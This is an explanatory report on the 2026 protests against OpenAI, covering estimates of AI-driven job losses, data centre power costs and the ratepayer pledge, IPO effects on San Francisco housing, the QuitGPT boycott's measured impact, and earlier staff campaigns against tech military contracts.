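In April 2026 Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng estimated that AI had reduced US payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) explains the method. Peng's team combined a score for how easily AI could displace workers in each occupation with an index, developed by economists at the International Monetary Fund, of how far AI complements workers instead of replacing them. For example, customer service representatives and interior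 designers are both exposed to AI, but designers score higher on the index because their work is less structured and requires site visits. The team then used a statistical regression to estimate AI's effect on employment.

The 16,000 is a net figure. *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that AI replaced about 25,000 jobs a month and added back about 9,000 by making other workers more productive. The estimate concerns payroll growth, so it includes people whom companies never hired, not just people they dismissed. Over a year it comes to 192,000 jobs, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the US labour force.

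Goldman inferred these losses from a regression, so the estimate could include some losses caused by other things that hurt the same occupations as AI, such as high interest rates. Peng also thought the true total was probably smaller, because the estimate did not fully account for hiring for data centre construction or the extra demand from AI-related gains in productivity and income.

Younger workers seem to be bearing most of the harm. In the occupations that AI can most easily take over, the gap in unemployment between workers under 30 and those aged 31 to 50 has widened sharply since before the pandemic. The market could therefore be much worse for a graduate looking for a first job in billing or customer service than the national average of 0.1 percentage point implies.

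By the time of the rally, Goldman had lowered its estimate of net job losses. *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put the figure at about 11,000 a month in late May. Almost all of the improvement came from data centre construction, which was adding about 9,000 jobs a month, rather than from better prospects for office workers.

### Layoffs and building sites

Goldman's update in December contained two larger numbers, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, warned readers not to compare directly.

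| Goldman's figure | Type | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 a month, April 2026 | Model estimate, net | Jobs that AI replaced, less those it added by making workers more productive |
| 11,000 a month, May 2026 | Model estimate, net | Jobs lost in industries affected by AI, partly offset by data centre construction |
| 208,000, May 2023 to October 2026 | Count of losses | Layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI |
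| 319,000, since 2022 | Estimate of gains | Construction jobs exposed to data centres, above the normal trend |

Subtracting 208,000 from 319,000 does not show that AI has created 111,000 jobs. The layoff count averages only about 5,000 a month, well below the model's estimates, because it omits hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. The construction jobs last only until the buildings are finished. They also go to different people, since a laid-off graphic designer in San Francisco is unlikely to become an electrician on a site in Louisiana.

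The layoff count also depends on the reasons companies choose to give. A chief executive may prefer to blame AI for job cuts rather than admit that sales are weak, which would inflate the count. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm keeps its own tally, said in April that whether or not AI is replacing the jobs, the money that paid for them is going to AI. A company might, for example, cut its marketing team to pay for AI used for other work.

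The trend in announced layoffs is also hard to read. Challenger's firm recorded 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May, about 40 per cent of all cuts employers announced that month, but only 1,265 in October. In its outlook for 2027, quoted in Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, Goldman expects little hiring and little firing for another year, before "AI displacement begins to have a larger impact in subsequent years".

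None of these figures separates OpenAI's effect on jobs from that of other AI companies. Peng's scores measure what AI in general can do in an occupation, and the layoff announcements cover tools from every supplier. OpenAI's market share would be a poor estimate of its effect, because if the company closed, most of its business customers would probably switch to Anthropic or Google without needing more staff. OpenAI is more clearly responsible for speeding up the change, since it released ChatGPT and keeps selling cheaper and more capable models, but Goldman's method cannot measure that effect.

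Goldman's estimates therefore support the speakers' claim that people are losing jobs to AI. In August, the bank described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). By October, it was warning that they had spread to finance, telecoms and administrative services.

### Electricity: how a data centre gets into a household bill

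For years technology companies powered most of their data centres from the ordinary grid, Inside Climate News reported. Households on that grid rely on the same power stations and lines, and can end up paying part of the data centres' costs.

A hypothetical utility with a million household customers builds a power line and a substation for a new data centre, at a cost of $60 million a year. If the regulator lets the utility recover the money from all its customers and assigns 40 per cent to households, each household pays $24 a year. If the data centre's demand also raises the wholesale price of power by 5 per cent, a household that spends $900 a year on power, excluding delivery, pays another $45.

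In this invented case, the price effect costs more than the new line and is harder to trace. It affects everyone who buys from the same market, including households whose utility serves no data centres. If the data centre closed after five years, the utility would still be paying for the line, and its remaining customers would have to cover the data centre's share as well.

A data centre can also lower other customers' bills. Grids have large fixed costs, and a big customer that pays more than it costs to serve helps cover them. This is most likely where the grid has spare capacity and the regulator makes the data centre pay for everything built to serve it.

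### The ratepayer pledge

On 4 March 2026 OpenAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, along with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and xAI. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, lists three promises in the pledge that match the three costs in the example above.

| Cost to households | What the companies promised | What could still go wrong |
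|---|---|---|
| Extra demand raises the price of power | To build, bring or buy new supply that covers their needs | The data centre may open years before the new power station |
| The utility builds new lines and substations | To pay for all the upgrades their data centres require | The company and the utility may disagree about which upgrades those are |
| The data centre uses less power than planned | To pay whether or not they use the power | The agreement may end before the utility has paid for the equipment |

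David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said the pledge meant that new data centres "would not increase electricity prices for residential consumers", according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). President Trump denied there was a problem to solve and said the data centres "need some P.R. help". Energy market experts disagreed with both men. On the day of the signing, *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge* (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026) reported that these experts expected ordinary Americans to keep paying part of the cost.

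Inside Climate News describes the pledge's promises as nonbinding, and the law firm Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* presents it as an industry commitment in place of new legal requirements. A family whose electricity bill went up would presumably have no claim against OpenAI.

Parts of the pledge could become binding later. The companies also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and state governments, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Once a utility and a company sign a contract on those terms, or a state regulator approves the rate, the utility can enforce it. Those agreements would be much better evidence than OpenAI's signature in March of whether the company is covering its own costs.

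OpenAI rents much of its computing power, and the White House text refers to power for "their data centers", so it is unclear whether OpenAI has promised anything about buildings that belong to someone else. Microsoft and Oracle, which both supply OpenAI, made the same promises, but landlords outside the seven signatories did not.

Holding OpenAI responsible for a particular household's electricity bill would require knowing which data centres it uses on that household's grid, how much power they draw and who paid to connect them. The speakers' claim is plausible where data centres are multiplying, but weaker for the Bay Area unless OpenAI's computing takes place on the same grid. Voters elsewhere shared the worry. Cameron cites a count by J.P. Morgan Asset Management in which 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 2026 went against development. The count is good evidence of how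 unpopular data centres had become, though people also objected to their water use.

### Housing: the share offering that has not happened

The fear about housing concerns an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Technology companies pay their staff partly in shares, which are hard to sell while the company is private. After an IPO, thousands of employees can sell at about the same time, and some will want to buy a home near work. San Francisco cannot build homes that quickly, so they bid against one another and everyone else. Buyers who lose out may then look in cheaper neighbourhoods or keep renting, which adds to the competition facing people who were never trying to buy the expensive houses.

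OpenAI took a first step towards an IPO in June 2026 by filing confidential papers with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator (Associated Press report in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO*, 2026). On 11 September, less than three weeks before the rally, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that "given everything happening with safety", this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". The listing that the speakers objected to was therefore at least three months away.

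Anthropic, also based in San Francisco, went ahead with its IPO in November, selling shares at $83 each and raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Very little of that money could have gone into houses at first. The pricing announcement from Anthropic (2026) implies that about $79.4 billion, before fees, went to the company, while existing shareholders sold only about $2 billion worth of shares. Employees gain from an IPO mainly later, when they can sell their own shares on the open market.

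OpenAI's staff have already received more than that without an IPO. In August the company reportedly bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, at a price that valued it at $852 billion. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, also lists employee sales of $6.6 billion in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2024. These sales total about $15 billion before tax. Some sellers will have left the Bay Area or already owned a home, but the sales still support the speakers' complaint better than an IPO with no date does.

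### What has happened to house prices

Reports of an AI effect on San Francisco housing began well before Anthropic's shares started trading. In June, city officials and estate agents told ABC7 San Francisco that they were already seeing early signs (*AI IPO boom set to transform San Francisco*, 2026). By August, *‘A million dollars over asking’* (Delouya, 2026) was describing a frenzy fuelled by AI wealth. Estate agents have an interest in telling buyers that prices are about to rise, and a house that sells for a million dollars over the asking price may have had a low asking price. But buyers and sellers may also have been expecting an IPO, and that could move prices before any employee had sold a share.

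The number of new millionaires is small for a city of more than 800,000 people. In *Anthropic and OpenAI are going public*, Bowers (2026) wrote in June that nearly 1,300 people across San Francisco had just learned they would soon be multimillionaires. Given the date, they were probably Anthropic employees. But even a few hundred of them looking for a house in the same spring could affect the housing market, because only a small fraction of the city's homes is for sale at any time.

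Home prices also depend on mortgage rates, housing construction and hiring at other companies. A fair test would compare neighbourhoods where many AI employees live with similar ones where few do, before and after the employees could sell their shares. OpenAI's three employee share sales would suit this test because their dates are known, but their effect would be hard to separate from Anthropic's because employees of both companies are looking for homes in the same city.

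An OpenAI listing could still have a larger effect than the private sales. Employees can now sell shares mainly when the company arranges it, but after a listing they could sell whenever they liked once any initial restrictions ended. Those who kept their shares may also have more to spend, because the funding round OpenAI was planning in September could value the company nearly two-thirds higher than the August buyback did.

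## The QuitGPT boycott and the other protests against OpenAI in 2026

QuitGPT is a campaign that asks people to stop paying for ChatGPT, delete the app and persuade others to do the same. Its organisers have claimed as many as 4.5 million supporters, but they estimate that it caused just over 200,000 cancellations. At $20 a month each, those would cost OpenAI about $48 million a year, roughly 0.2 per cent of its revenue at the time. The boycott was part of a wider backlash that probably pushed OpenAI to amend its Pentagon deal in March.

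### Who started QuitGPT and what it asks

A loose coalition of activists and digital organisers created the QuitGPT campaign around the end of January 2026, after public records revealed Greg Brockman's donation to MAGA Inc., according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. In an interview with Psst, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose information safely, the organisers said their first Instagram post got 20 million views (*Raving Against the Machine*). The boycott was already about a month old when OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, although Local News Matters described it as a reaction to that deal. The deal made the boycott much bigger.

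The early campaign also objected to ICE's use of a hiring tool built on OpenAI's model, as Futurism reported in February. The campaign's website said the boycott would end if OpenAI's executives committed to stop all donations to "Trump, Republicans, and their Big Tech SuperPAC" (QuitGPT). After the Pentagon deal, the organisers also demanded that OpenAI refuse to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. They told Psst that they are "not an anti-AI movement".

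OpenAI could meet these terms more easily than those of the DevDay coalition, because QuitGPT would let it keep the Pentagon contract if it ruled out two uses, and OpenAI says it already has. Brockman's decision in June not to donate more for the time being also partly meets them. But the organisers want their demands "met and verified", and outsiders cannot verify a contract that OpenAI has published only in extracts.

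### How the boycott is supposed to work

QuitGPT argued on its website that ChatGPT's lead was fragile because the chatbot was losing market share, OpenAI was losing a lot of money, and many users were young, progressive and unaware of the alternatives. The campaign hoped that losing enough users would "push OpenAI over the edge" and make other chief executives think twice about getting close to Trump.

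Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian who promoted the boycott early on, made a more general case in The Guardian. In a passage that appears in IFP's *Quit ChatGPT* (2026), he argued that the great boycotts succeeded because anyone could choose a different coffee or beer "on a Tuesday afternoon". His examples were the campaigns against Nestlé in 1977 and Bud Light in 2023, which had a clear target and plenty of substitutes. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* was more doubtful, arguing that consumer boycotts seldom work even when people understand the product and have alternatives, and that most AI users have neither advantage.

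Bregman seems closer to the truth on the second point. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) reports that one in five chatbot users had more than one such app installed by early 2026, up from one in twenty at the end of 2023. But being able to switch easily also makes it easy for people who quit ChatGPT to come back, which is a problem for the campaign.

**Lost subscriptions.** A subscriber who cancels ChatGPT Plus costs OpenAI $20 a month. But most users have no subscription to cancel. Alberto puts ChatGPT's individual subscribers at 35 million out of some 900 million weekly users, or about one in 25. A free user who leaves shrinks the audience for OpenAI's advertisements but also saves the company the cost of answering their questions.

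Business customers are a bigger obstacle. They supplied more than half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026), and an employee who objects to the Pentagon deal cannot cancel an employer's contract. But employees and students can ask their institutions to cancel. The organisers told Psst that one supporter gathered 500 signatures urging the University of Edinburgh to drop a contract worth over a million dollars a year. That is as much as about 4,200 Plus subscriptions, so institutions may be a better target for the campaign than individuals.

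When customers move to a competitor, OpenAI loses their money and the competitor can use it to build a better product. But switching may do little for the protesters' cause. Perrin Milliken, who works for a climate nonprofit and attended the March protest, told Platformer that the week's events had led her to switch from ChatGPT to Gemini. Google, which makes Gemini, also supplies the Pentagon. Even Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms, had recently taken part in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone swarms.

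Bad publicity can hurt OpenAI's reputation even among people who never cancel a subscription, including investors. QuitGPT put out a new statement in June after reports that OpenAI had filed for a stock market listing (Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*). But bad publicity may not change what people do. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs the company Verb, said in October that people who call themselves anti-AI are "using it", according to TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026). Their use of AI is consistent with objecting to one company or one contract, but it does limit how many of them will give up a useful tool.

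OpenAI depends on researchers whom its rivals would gladly hire. The boycott's organisers told Psst that many technology workers had thanked them and that some were thinking of leaving their jobs. They also mentioned "some big employee resignations" since the launch, but did not name anyone or show that the boycott was the reason. Resignations could weaken the pressure on OpenAI, because the people who object most would no longer work there. Staff who stayed have achieved more, as they made Brockman back down over his second $25 million.

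### Pledges and cancellations

The campaign's public count rose quickly. TechRadar reported 17,000 pledges early on, and Futurism reported 700,000 supporters later in February. The count was over 1.5 million by 2 March (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*) and 2.5 million within days. By June it had reached four million, according to Tom's Guide. The organisers made the highest claim, 4.5 million, to Psst.

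Most of these people may never have cancelled anything. A footnote on the campaign's website defined taking action as having "shared on social media or joined" on the site. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reported that the 2.5 million included people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott. A commenter discussing *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the counter included anyone who had ticked any of the boxes.

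Several reports did not make this distinction. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026) described the February total as the number of people who had pledged to cancel a paid subscription, but noted that nobody had independently verified it. VU Amsterdam's *The growing popularity of the Boycot ChatGPT campaign* (2026) said that millions had responded to the call to stop using ChatGPT. MediaPost reported that the website claimed 1.5 million cancellations of paid subscriptions, which would have been more than 4 per cent of all individual subscribers. Psst's introduction to its own interview credited the campaign with getting over four million people to cancel.

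In that interview, the organisers gave a far lower figure, estimating that they had "directly caused over 200,000 subscription cancellations", about one for every 22 supporters. Psst did not verify the figure, and the method behind it is not public. A campaign has no reason to understate its success, so 200,000 is probably the best available number, though the true one could well be smaller.

### What happened to the apps

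The first independent measurements date from the Pentagon deal. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, the day after OpenAI announced the deal, US removals of the ChatGPT app rose 295 per cent from the day before, and one-star reviews rose 775 per cent. Over the four days to 3 March, daily removals averaged about three times their level in the previous 30 days.

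The organisers told Psst that uninstalls had risen by almost 600 per cent, twice Sensor Tower's figure for the worst day. Neither percentage comes with a number of people, so either could mean thousands of removals or millions. Removing the app does not cancel a subscription, so some people who deleted ChatGPT may have kept paying for it.

The number of active ChatGPT users changed much less. Daily users in the United States fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday, but presumably partly because fewer people use ChatGPT for work at weekends. Lee put the fall compared with the previous week at 2 per cent. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3 per cent on Monday 2 March.

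Claude benefited over the same few days. It rose from 124th in Apple's US App Store on 28 January to first by 28 February. On 2 March, for the first time, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT. The ranking reflects new downloads rather than audience size, and ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

QuitGPT was responsible for only part of the rise in Claude's downloads. US downloads had already risen by 37 per cent on Friday 27 February, when the main news for most of the day was Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI announced its own deal only late that evening. Many of those who downloaded Claude may have been rewarding Anthropic for its refusal, or curious about an app that was suddenly in the news.

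Alberto reports that ChatGPT's share of the US market for chatbot apps fell from 69.1 per cent in January 2025 to 45.3 per cent in January 2026, while Gemini and Grok gained share. This happened before any organised boycott existed. The campaign used the decline as proof that OpenAI was vulnerable, but the decline also makes the boycott's effect harder to detect, since ChatGPT would probably have lost more share in 2026 without a boycott.

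### An estimate of the lost revenue

The estimates below assume that everyone who cancelled did so because of the boycott, was paying $20 a month, would otherwise have paid for another year, and did not come back. They compare the loss with OpenAI's annualised revenue of $25 billion at the end of February.

| Basis | Cancellations | Loss over a year | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisers' estimate | 200,000 | $48 million | 0.2% |
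| Alberto's hypothetical case | 500,000 | $120 million | 0.5% |
| MediaPost's figure from the campaign's site | 1.5 million | $360 million | 1.4% |

In Alberto's drastic hypothetical scenario, 10 million people left, of whom 5 per cent, or 500,000, had been paying. He called even that loss a "rounding error".

Most of the assumptions overstate the loss. Some subscribers will have returned, and others were going to cancel anyway. But a few may have had more expensive plans, and the estimate leaves out people who would have subscribed later but now won't. Even if the true loss were double the figure in the middle row, it would be less than 1 per cent of revenue.

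The organisers also told Psst that the cancellations had reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, so it had no market price that could fall. The organisers may have assumed that the company's value shrinks in proportion to its revenue. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) reported a valuation of $852 billion in June, and 0.2 per cent of that is about $1.7 billion, close to the organisers' figure.

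### OpenAI's growth since the boycott

ChatGPT kept growing, and by June it had reached a billion monthly app users, faster than any other app, according to Sensor Tower figures in TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

The revenue figures are more mixed. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by 18 per cent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, and that Anthropic overtook it on quarterly revenue for the first time. The wave of cancellations came right before that quarter, but it would explain only a small part of the gap between the two companies. Losing 1.5 million subscribers would have cost OpenAI $90 million over the quarter, while Anthropic's growth figures imply that it took in about $11.5 billion, nearly $5 billion more than OpenAI. Anthropic also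 counts sales through its cloud partners more generously, which accounts for some of the gap.

OpenAI's revenue rose by almost 50 per cent in the third quarter, to $10 billion. Business revenue doubled from the previous quarter, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). If that is right, and businesses supplied just over half of the $10 billion, then revenue from everyone else rose from about $4.2 billion to a little under $5 billion. So the part of OpenAI's business that a consumer boycott can reach seems to have kept growing, though more slowly than the rest.

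OpenAI's growth then stopped for a while. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, while its quarterly performance was running nearly 20 per cent below its own projections (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026)). *OpenAI's Run Rate Is Flat at $50 Billion, WSJ Reports* (Pritchard, 2026) attributes the November figure to the Wall Street Journal. Aggressive price cuts or competition from Anthropic are much more likely to have caused the flat period than the DevDay rally, which took place around the time it began but has no known connection to it. EconoTimes also reports that OpenAI has since lowered the valuation it is seeking from investors to $1.25 trillion and aims to list in the first half of 2027.

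QuitGPT was right that OpenAI loses a lot of money. Its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, and it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. But as long as investors are willing to cover losses on that scale, a boycott that costs OpenAI $12 million a quarter will not bankrupt it.

### The protest of 3 March

QuitGPT scheduled its first big rally for 4 p.m. on Tuesday 3 March, outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. About three dozen people came, by Platformer's count. They chalked "No killer robots" on the pavement and shouted "Quit your job!" as employees went in and out. Security guards kept everyone off OpenAI's property, Local News Matters reported.

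The organisers later called the rally a great success. Platformer's reporter was less sure, calling it "maybe the first draft" of a movement. The protesters all disliked the idea of OpenAI helping the military, but their other concerns varied and included data centres, billionaires, jobs and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. David Krueger, a computer science professor, told the crowd that AI "will kill everybody". Most of the people Platformer spoke to used AI regularly. Several already preferred Claude, so they could support a boycott of OpenAI but not add to it by quitting ChatGPT.

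### Did public pressure cause the contract amendments?

The rally cannot have caused the changes to OpenAI's Pentagon deal, because OpenAI announced the new surveillance wording on the night of Monday 2 March and the rally took place the following afternoon (Farrell, 2026, *Pentagon deal sparks protest outside of OpenAI HQ in San Francisco*). Several of the protesters already knew about the changes and thought they were inadequate. Niki Dupuis told Local News Matters that nothing in the deal gave her confidence that OpenAI's limits were as strict as Anthropic's.

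The wider backlash is a much more likely explanation for the renegotiation. OpenAI announced the deal on a Friday night, uninstalls quadrupled on Saturday, and by Monday the company had reopened the terms. Altman had sought the changes himself and admitted that the original deal looked bad. OpenAI probably would not have gone back to a difficult customer within three days if the public had received the deal calmly.

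It is much less certain which part of the backlash mattered most. Users were leaving, lawyers were criticizing the published wording in detail, and staff were unhappy. Farrell reported that more than 900 OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter asking their companies not to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Amodei wrote in his leaked memo that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms mainly because it "cared about placating employees". His claim came from a competitor and concerned the original deal, but it is consistent with OpenAI's earlier hesitation over the ChatGPT portal.

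The amendments addressed the gaps on surveillance that lawyers and privacy groups had identified, but not autonomous weapons, which both the employees' letter and the protesters had raised. They also did not address political donations, QuitGPT's original complaint, so satisfying the boycott does not seem to have been OpenAI's main aim. Detailed criticism of the text probably shaped what changed, while the cancellations and staff anger made OpenAI act faster.

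QuitGPT's organisers made the fairly modest claim to Psst that both public pressure and "internal employee pressure" influence these companies. They also said Altman had admitted at a staff meeting that he had handled the deal badly. OpenAI could agree to the amendments easily, because it had said from the start that the deal excluded mass domestic surveillance. Getting clearer wording from the company was a smaller victory than getting it to give something up.

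Platformer reported later that week that OpenAI was back in talks with the Pentagon over more safeguards because the first changes had failed to reassure the public. The rally could have contributed to those talks, but it is not known whether they led to anything.

### The year's other protests

| Date and place | Organisers | Size | Tactic | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, San Francisco | QuitGPT | About three dozen | Rally at OpenAI's headquarters | No mass surveillance or autonomous weapons |
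| 11 July, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Low hundreds | March to three AI companies | A conditional pause by all leading developers |
| 10 August, Washington | Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT | Over 30 | Two-hour occupation, 13 arrests | Politicians should "Dump Big Tech" |
| 14 August, Bellevue | A national campaign against AI expansion | Unknown | Entering OpenAI's lobby in costume | Opposition to AI expansion |
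| 17 September, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race, to judge by the rally's name | Unknown | Rally outside the Dreamforce conference | Presumably the same pause |
| 29 September, San Francisco | Bay Resistance and allies | About 100 | Rally outside DevDay | End military and ICE contracts, sign the pledge |
| 20 October, 50 cities | Irreplaceable | About two dozen in San Francisco | Walkouts and rallies | A freeze on development until there are rules |

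The July march was the largest of these in San Francisco. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) reports that it went from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The marchers demanded only that the chief executive of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing the development of frontier models, the most advanced ones, "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) describes joining because the demand was clear and a company could conceivably meet it, and having no interest in a march against AI in general.

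Smaller groups got attention by entering buildings where OpenAI has offices. In Washington, students went into the building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office and unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future". Police ended the occupation and arrested 13 students for unlawful entry (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). Some of the students' signs read "OpenAI bought my Senator", although OpenAI says it has never given money to candidates. Four days later, in the Seattle suburb of Bellevue, protesters dressed as rogue AI agents in hot pink vests walked into OpenAI's lobby with balloons and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI". That protest also drew national attention (Bishop, 2026, *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*). It may have been part of the same series as the Washington occupation, whose organisers had announced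 actions in more than 20 states that month.

Organizers held two of the year's rallies at other groups' events to find an audience. Twelve days before DevDay, protesters gathered outside Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, on its last morning (Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). The choice suggests that they were targeting the technology industry as a whole, since Salesforce mainly sells business software and is not a leading developer of AI models.

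Irreplaceable, a nonprofit founded in August by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions, organised the October walkouts. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported only about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, but there were rallies in 50 cities and on campuses that day. Unlike the July marchers, the October protesters directed much of their demand at Congress, which could impose a freeze without the companies' agreement.

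### Ending contracts and stopping development

OpenAI could stop working with the Pentagon and ICE immediately, without consulting its competitors or slowing its development of more powerful models. If all AI companies paused development of new models, they could still let the military and ICE use the existing ones.

The conditional pause is a smaller demand than it first appears. A chief executive could commit to it with almost no immediate effect on the company, because the pause would begin only if every rival also stopped. Anthropic has come close to making this commitment. Sloan quotes the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, as saying that it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This depends on systems for checking that everyone has really stopped, which do not yet exist. Dropping a military customer would change the world less,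 but it is a more definite step for the company to take, and anyone could tell afterwards whether it had happened.

The two aims can also work against each other. QuitGPT sends customers from OpenAI to its rivals, above all to Anthropic, which is developing frontier models just as quickly. People who switch to Anthropic but want it to stop would be helping to pay for its research. The July marchers evidently did not see Anthropic as the good alternative, since they protested outside its office too. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, avoids the problem in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026) by calling for a boycott of all generative AI. But people who quit every chatbot have no easy substitute, and Bregman considered having one the main strength of the QuitGPT boycott.

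The groups often join each other's protests. The Sunrise Movement helped QuitGPT organise the Washington occupation and then joined the coalition outside DevDay. Max Blair, an organiser with Stop the AI Race, spoke at Irreplaceable's rally in October. Krueger, who fears human extinction, attended QuitGPT's protest about surveillance and weapons in March. He told Platformer that he wanted a "broad anti-AI coalition", but QuitGPT's organisers say they are not against AI and might not want to join it.

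## What earlier campaigns against technology contracts achieved

Earlier campaigns have sometimes made technology companies drop a project or cut off a customer, but the largest companies have kept working for armed forces and immigration agencies. Google gave up a Pentagon drone project in 2018 after thousands of staff objected, then signed a classified deal with the Pentagon in 2026. Given this record, OpenAI is unlikely to abandon its military work under pressure. A promise to keep its models out of deportation work looks more achievable, because OpenAI would probably give up very little by making it.

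| Company and contract | Main pressure | Demand | Response | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Staff | Cancel it and never build warfare technology | Let the contract lapse and ruled out AI weapons | Google dropped the pledge on weapons in 2025 |
| Microsoft and Salesforce, immigration agencies, 2018 | Staff | Cancel or re-examine the contracts | Kept them | No concession |
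| Google and Amazon, Project Nimbus | Staff and outside groups | End the contract | Kept it | No concession |
| Microsoft, Israeli military unit, 2025 | Press, staff and outside groups | End the military's use of its cloud | Cut off some services to one unit | No known reversal |
| Google, classified Pentagon deal, 2026 | Staff | Refuse the deal | Signed it | No concession |
| Citizens Bank, loans to ICE detention companies, 2026 | Community groups and depositors | Stop lending | Said it would end the credit agreements | Too early to tell |

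### Project Maven and Google's return to military work

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI and help find targets. Google joined that September through a contractor, ECS Federal, an arrangement The Intercept (2018) described as an attempt to conceal the contract. After the press revealed Google's role in March 2018, more than 4,000 employees signed a protest letter and at least a dozen resigned, according to ITPro Today's *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash*. In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* quotes the letter, in which employees asked Google to cancel Maven and promise that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology".

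On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that "there will be no follow-on to Maven". Google let the existing contract run until March 2019, but its staff had made it give up a good deal of future business. Executives had played Maven down as a $9 million contract, while The Intercept found that the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

That month Google also published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". In the same document, it promised to continue working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. Common Dreams (2018) relayed a report that Google had not ruled out other military AI contracts. The staff had largely won their first demand, and had won a much weaker version of the second.

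Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. In April 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that close to 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and that the total later reached about 1,000. That was about a quarter of the Maven total, although Google had grown considerably since then.

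Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened technology workers' influence. She also said Google had learned from Maven and made organising harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said many staff did not know about the deal. Google could also point out that several rivals had accepted similar terms, and that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing them.

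Resignations did not change Google's position either. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, spent two months trying to prevent the deal, then left and explained the decision in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. In June, a Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, followed in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

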